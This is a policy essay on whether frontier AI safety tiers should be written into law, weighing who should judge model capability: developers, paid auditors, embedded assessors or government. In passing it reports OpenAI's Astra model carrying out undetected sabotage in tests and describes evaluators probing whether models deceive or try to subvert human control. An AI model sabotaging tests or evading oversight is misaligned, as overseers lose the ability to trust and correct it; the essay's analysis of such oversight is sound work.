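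### The case for legal use

Capability tracks danger better than computation does. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. It could beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly used too little training computation for California's vetoed SB 1047 to have covered it. Computation is also getting harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the repeated work twice. If models start to learn continuously after release, all their ordinary use might count as training.

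But capability can be a worse legal trigger than computation even if it is a better indicator of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when developers find them hardest to assess. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, deal with this by using computation as a first filter and capability to determine whether a model needs more safeguards. This approach seems right, and it supports having some kind of capability tier, though not any particular company's.

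The second premise is that developers know their models best. They have the training records, the unreleased versions and the staff who watched the model fail. But this knowledge doesn't guarantee that a company will argue well about its model's risks. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report didn't establish it. That evidence included a small internal survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests.

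Setting a threshold also means judging how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits, which has little to do with knowing the model. A virologist at an AI company may know better than any official what a model can do with a virus, but that doesn't entitle the virologist to decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set such limits.

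Third, a threshold known in advance should let companies plan and courts enforce, though it probably helps more with planning. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which its models can meet by doubling the pace of AI progress, was first seriously tested in the second half of 2026. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

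Outsiders then read the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

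The main published figure comes from METR, which estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. A company that sees a figure like 1.9 has good reason to start preparing its safeguards, but a court that had to decide whether the figure had reached 2 would have no clear answer, because the confidence interval includes values both below and above 2.

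Competition is probably the best reason for a law. Suppose a set of safeguards costs each of two rivals $100 million, and a company that adopts them alone also loses $300 million in sales to the other. Each might willingly pay for the safeguards but not accept the lost sales, which a law binding both would prevent. Without such a law, companies tend not to stick to their thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a frontier lab's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger even when a model hasn't technically crossed a threshold, so a legal threshold would matter most when the danger is disputed.

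This works, however, only if the law holds rivals to the same requirements. Under a law like California's, a rival that promised nothing still gains the $300 million, which gives a company that made a promise a reason to withdraw it. A national law also has little control over training in other countries, which is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonize their rules, including their standards of evidence. Some relaxations are also improvements. For example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing in 2024 partly so that it could test better.

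### The case against

Once a tier costs money, whoever writes it has a reason to set the threshold high, and whoever runs the tests has a reason not to try very hard. The same incentives distorted credit ratings and banks' risk models. Suppose the top tier would cost a developer $200 million in delay and extra security, and the regulator catches half of the companies that avoid it through weak testing. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for a single violation is $500,000, so cheating is cheaper than complying. With a fine of $600 million, the European maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, the expected fine is $300 million, which is more than the cost of complying.

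Large fines help only if someone can tell a weak test from a thorough one. It would be better to take the definition and some of the testing out of the developer's hands. The regulator could define the tier, accept the developer's results as a starting point, and have someone else repeat a random tenth of the tests. Developers sometimes rate their own models strictly, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but both were following policies they had written themselves, and the consequences were manageable for them.

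Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if discovering a dangerous property brings a model under the law, developers have a reason not to look for such properties or publish what they find. The public relies heavily on developers for what it knows about these models. OpenAI might have disclosed less about Astra's undetected sabotage in tests if the disclosure had moved the model into a more expensive legal tier.

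A law can remove much of this incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests and publish the results, whatever they are, and by applying the "cannot rule out" standard, under which a company gains nothing from weak tests. But the law would cover only the tests that the regulator thought to require. A researcher who wants to investigate a new danger would still need permission from a manager who knows how a bad result would hurt the company.

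Tiers that companies wrote separately would also burden them unequally, as the earlier comparison of their hacking thresholds showed. Each company did choose its own promises, as carmakers choose how long a guarantee to offer. But car buyers will pay more for a longer guarantee because it benefits them, whereas an AI developer's safeguards mostly protect strangers, so the more careful company is left with higher costs. A common minimum would remove most of this inequality between large companies, though it would weigh more on small ones. A $50 million safeguard is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $60 million.

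Statutes also go out of date faster than legislators amend them, and the tests may go out of date even faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The usual proposed solution is to let a regulator update the details, as happens with toy standards. The statute could add some pressure by making each tier lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed or replaced it. Companies would gain from delay if the duties then disappeared, but they would want the regulator to finish on time if every model above a certain amount of computation moved to the top tier until a new definition was ready.

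The last objection is that phrases like "many hardened real-world critical systems" are too vague to enforce. Courts regularly apply vague phrases such as "reasonable care", but they work out what they mean from earlier decisions, and road accidents supply thousands of those. Frontier models might produce only a few disputes a year, each about different technology. A regulator could partly make up for this with advance rulings. The developer would submit its evidence, and the regulator would say within perhaps 30 days whether it considered the model to be in the tier. The law could also attach penalties to clear facts, such as whether the developer ran the required tests and recorded a determination before the deadline.

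### Who decides

Most of these replies give someone other than the developer a part in the determination. Company executives now make the final decision, and they have access to everything and can act quickly. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and an outsider probably couldn't act that fast. But the same executives have to explain to investors the cost of any delay.

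The most familiar alternative is to pay an outside firm to do the evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

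An auditor whose client can replace it has much the same conflict of interest as a rating agency. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports should not be teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture has many other clients, but the unit that does this work may come to depend on AI developers. If a levy on all large developers paid for the audits and the regulator assigned the auditors, auditors would have less reason to be lenient in order to keep a contract.

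An evaluator can also work inside a company without taking its money. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, although it used Anthropic's models free of charge. According to Bot Mutiny, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". The company says some of the relevant information could help criminals or competitors if made public, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

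The arrangement leaves outsiders unable to check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But a company facing a fine would want to contest the evidence, so the law would need a procedure for hearing it in private, as courts already have for trade secrets.

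OpenAI's version is more restricted. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's role sounds a lot like contract work.

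*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce staff have six weeks, from early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, controls the text of its report, and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the complete findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

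Critics focused on the assessors' limited contact with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise.

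For legal tiers, the subject of the pilot matters more than these restrictions. The four organizations are examining how models behave and whether safeguards work, but OpenAI hasn't asked any of them to decide whether a model is High or Critical. The ban on publishing results about internal models would also be a serious problem in a tier decision, because OpenAI placed its main restrictions on Astra weeks before releasing it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but assessors shouldn't have to wait to publish a finding that a model belongs in a higher tier.

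Government evaluators have also tested models before release, under voluntary arrangements. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Officials can use secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and a statute could require companies to give them access. They don't depend on the developer for fees, but politicians can pressure them in either direction. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a shortage of technical expertise in government.

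| Who decides | Access | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but may know less about attackers | None | Days |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weak if the client can replace it | Depends on the contract |
| Unpaid embedded assessor | Deep at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI, and set by the company in both | High, but with small teams | No fees, but needs the company's permission to continue | Six weeks to four months in recent cases |
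| Government evaluator | Voluntary now, but a statute could compel it | Good on threats, short of technical staff | No commercial tie, but exposed to politics | Depends on staff and procedure |

The main reason not to hand the whole decision to outsiders is that outside review can be slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models in November, 16 weeks later. It seems best to let the developer make a quick provisional decision and have an outsider with guaranteed access check it afterwards. The provisional decision should err on the side of caution, because a developer can remove unnecessary safeguards later but can't undo an attack.

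### Rival proposals

Some experts would base the law on something other than capability tiers. Koessler and colleagues discuss thresholds for risk itself, which many safety-critical industries use. In British nuclear power, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such limits apply directly to what society cares about. They make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is fine, and they leave engineers free to choose the safeguards.

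The risk is hard to estimate. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack, and five groups a year would attempt one with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by 0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, which is far too little for any realistic trial to detect. If safeguards keep 99% of such groups from getting help, the limit rises a hundredfold to 2 points, which a trial with a few thousand people could detect. But if fifty groups would try instead of five, the limit with those safeguards is 0.2 points, and nobody knows whether five or fifty is closer to the truth.

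Koessler and colleagues therefore don't recommend risk thresholds as a strict rule for now. They would use them to help set capability thresholds, and let companies rely mainly on those. The calculation above is useful for this because it shows which assumptions a capability threshold depends on. Someone who thinks a threshold is too strict can then say whether they dispute the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards or the acceptable risk.

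Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their sample clause, the law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They argue that leading companies change much more slowly than their models. They compare AI to finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast AI with medicines, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory. A law that regulates companies can also cover dangers that aren't properties of any model, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

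A spending threshold would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It also doesn't show which of a large company's models need the most protection, so regulators would still need a way to rank them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements could depend on a model's properties, as long as those properties don't determine whether the law applies. Their proposal therefore combines fairly easily with tiers. Companies above a certain size would have to test their models, and the results would determine what safeguards each model needs.

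In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and co-authors propose starting with broad principles under close supervision and writing more specific rules as the risks and safety practices become clearer. The history of the tiers supports this approach, since Anthropic repeatedly found that detailed commitments were wrong in ways it hadn't foreseen, and a principle would still have applied after those discoveries. But the approach needs a regulator that understands the technology well enough to challenge a company's interpretation of the principles. A weak regulator would in practice leave the companies to supervise themselves.

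Maldonado suggests a regularly updated official definition of dangerous capabilities, which would give companies more certainty than a principle. It would need at least as much expertise, though, because officials would have to write the definition as well as apply it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that regulators could do this well while experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

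Anthropic prefers that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, because nobody can yet specify future tests and safeguards in detail. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies do this through voluntary arrangements until governments take it on. METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report shows why this would be hard to write into law. METR thought the model was safe but the argument for its safety was inadequate, so a law that punished inadequate arguments would have punished Anthropic over a model METR considered safe. A regulator could instead send the argument back with a deadline for revising it, and fine only companies that ignore the deadline.

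### A compromise

A law could combine the better parts of these proposals, using a company's spending to decide who is covered and then applying four rules:

- The regulator defines a minimum tier for each serious danger, and a model is in the tier unless the developer shows that it isn't.
- Companies may add stricter tiers of their own, and the regulator can enforce them while they last.
- A company that wants to loosen a tier must give 60 days' public notice, and the old version still applies to models already in training. It can tighten a tier immediately.
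- When a test changes, the developer runs both versions, and the stricter result counts until the regulator has explained the difference.

The second and third rules are in tension. A company that can't quickly withdraw its promises will make fewer of them, so the notice period has to be short. Sixty days would still be a real change, since neither Anthropic's policy nor California's law now requires advance notice.

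A law that fixes tiers is hardest to apply to a model whose danger nobody can rule out. Suppose the minimum tier covers any model that raises novices' chance of completing a set of laboratory steps by at least five percentage points. A developer runs a trial with 80 people in each group. Five succeed without the model and nine with it, a rise of five points, but the 95% confidence interval is from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 14. The developer's biologists think the model is probably harmless, and two outside experts disagree.

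Under the first rule, the model is in the tier, and the developer must have misuse filters, identity checks and stronger security in place before release. An outside assessor with full access then has 60 days to check the trial. The developer can try to get the model out of the tier with a larger trial. If the model gives no help, that trial would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rise is below five points. Many companies would decide it is cheaper to keep the filters.

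Suppose the regulator replaces one of its quick virology tests while the trial is running, and the model passes the old version but falls just short on the new one. The model stays in the tier until the regulator has worked out why the results differ. The company had also promised, in a stricter tier of its own, to let only approved laboratories use such a model for biology. It now wants to drop that promise because a rival sells to everyone. It can do so for its next model after 60 days, but not for this one, so it will lose some sales and may promise less next time.

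This outcome seems acceptable because the duties are affordable. It should take stronger evidence to halt development than to require filters. This standard works for biology, where filters reduce the danger while evidence is gathered. It works less well for automated research, where the company's own staff use the model and filters against outsiders don't help.

A rule that halts development in cases of doubt would have stopped Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, possibly for months, because the estimate was 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that requires proof might take effect only after the acceleration had ended. The law could instead require a 30-day pause when there is doubt. During the pause, the regulator would see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and would have to either justify an extension or let the pause end. Thirty days probably wouldn't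 be enough to settle the number, since METR still had wide uncertainty after eleven weeks. But public officials, rather than the company's executives, would then decide whether to continue without knowing.
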